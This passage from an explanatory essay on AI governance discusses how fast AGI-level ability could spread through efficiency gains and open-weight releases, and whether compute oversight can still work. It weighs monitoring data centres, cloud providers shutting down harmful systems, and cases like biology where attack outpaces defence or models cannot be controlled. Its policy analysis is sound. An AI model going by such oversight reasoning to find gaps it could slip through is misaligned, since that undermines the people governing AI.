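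The length of the warning depends on how the ability spreads. In the three-actor example, the university group could train its own model four years after the lab if efficiency improved tenfold a year. But if current lags continued, it could download a similar open-weight model after perhaps four to ten months. Rules about when companies may publish weights could therefore matter more than limits on training. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving trusted researchers access to dangerous models instead of publishing them, because developers can't take back a model once it is published.

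Compute would also matter after training, even if Byrnes is right about the hardware. If one gaming card can run one AGI at human speed, an H100 could run about 12, based on its speed alone. A person with one card would then have one AGI, while a company with a million H100s would have about 12 million. Governments could still find the company's data centres, and a cloud provider could check who its customers are and shut down a harmful system that needed many copies. The company could also use its many more AGIs to detect attacks and defend against them.

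This advantage helps less when attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. Some dangerous tools also need little compute to begin with. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Pilz and colleagues therefore warn that overseeing compute may not be enough if an AI model lets one person do great harm, or if nobody can control models of a given ability.

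Compute-based rules work best if AGI comes from large training runs, or if the first version of a new algorithm needs a large cluster and takes years to become efficient. In Byrnes's scenario, governments would have neither a large run to inspect nor years to prepare. They would have to notice a promising algorithm while it was still running on toy models, and persuade its inventors not to publish it.
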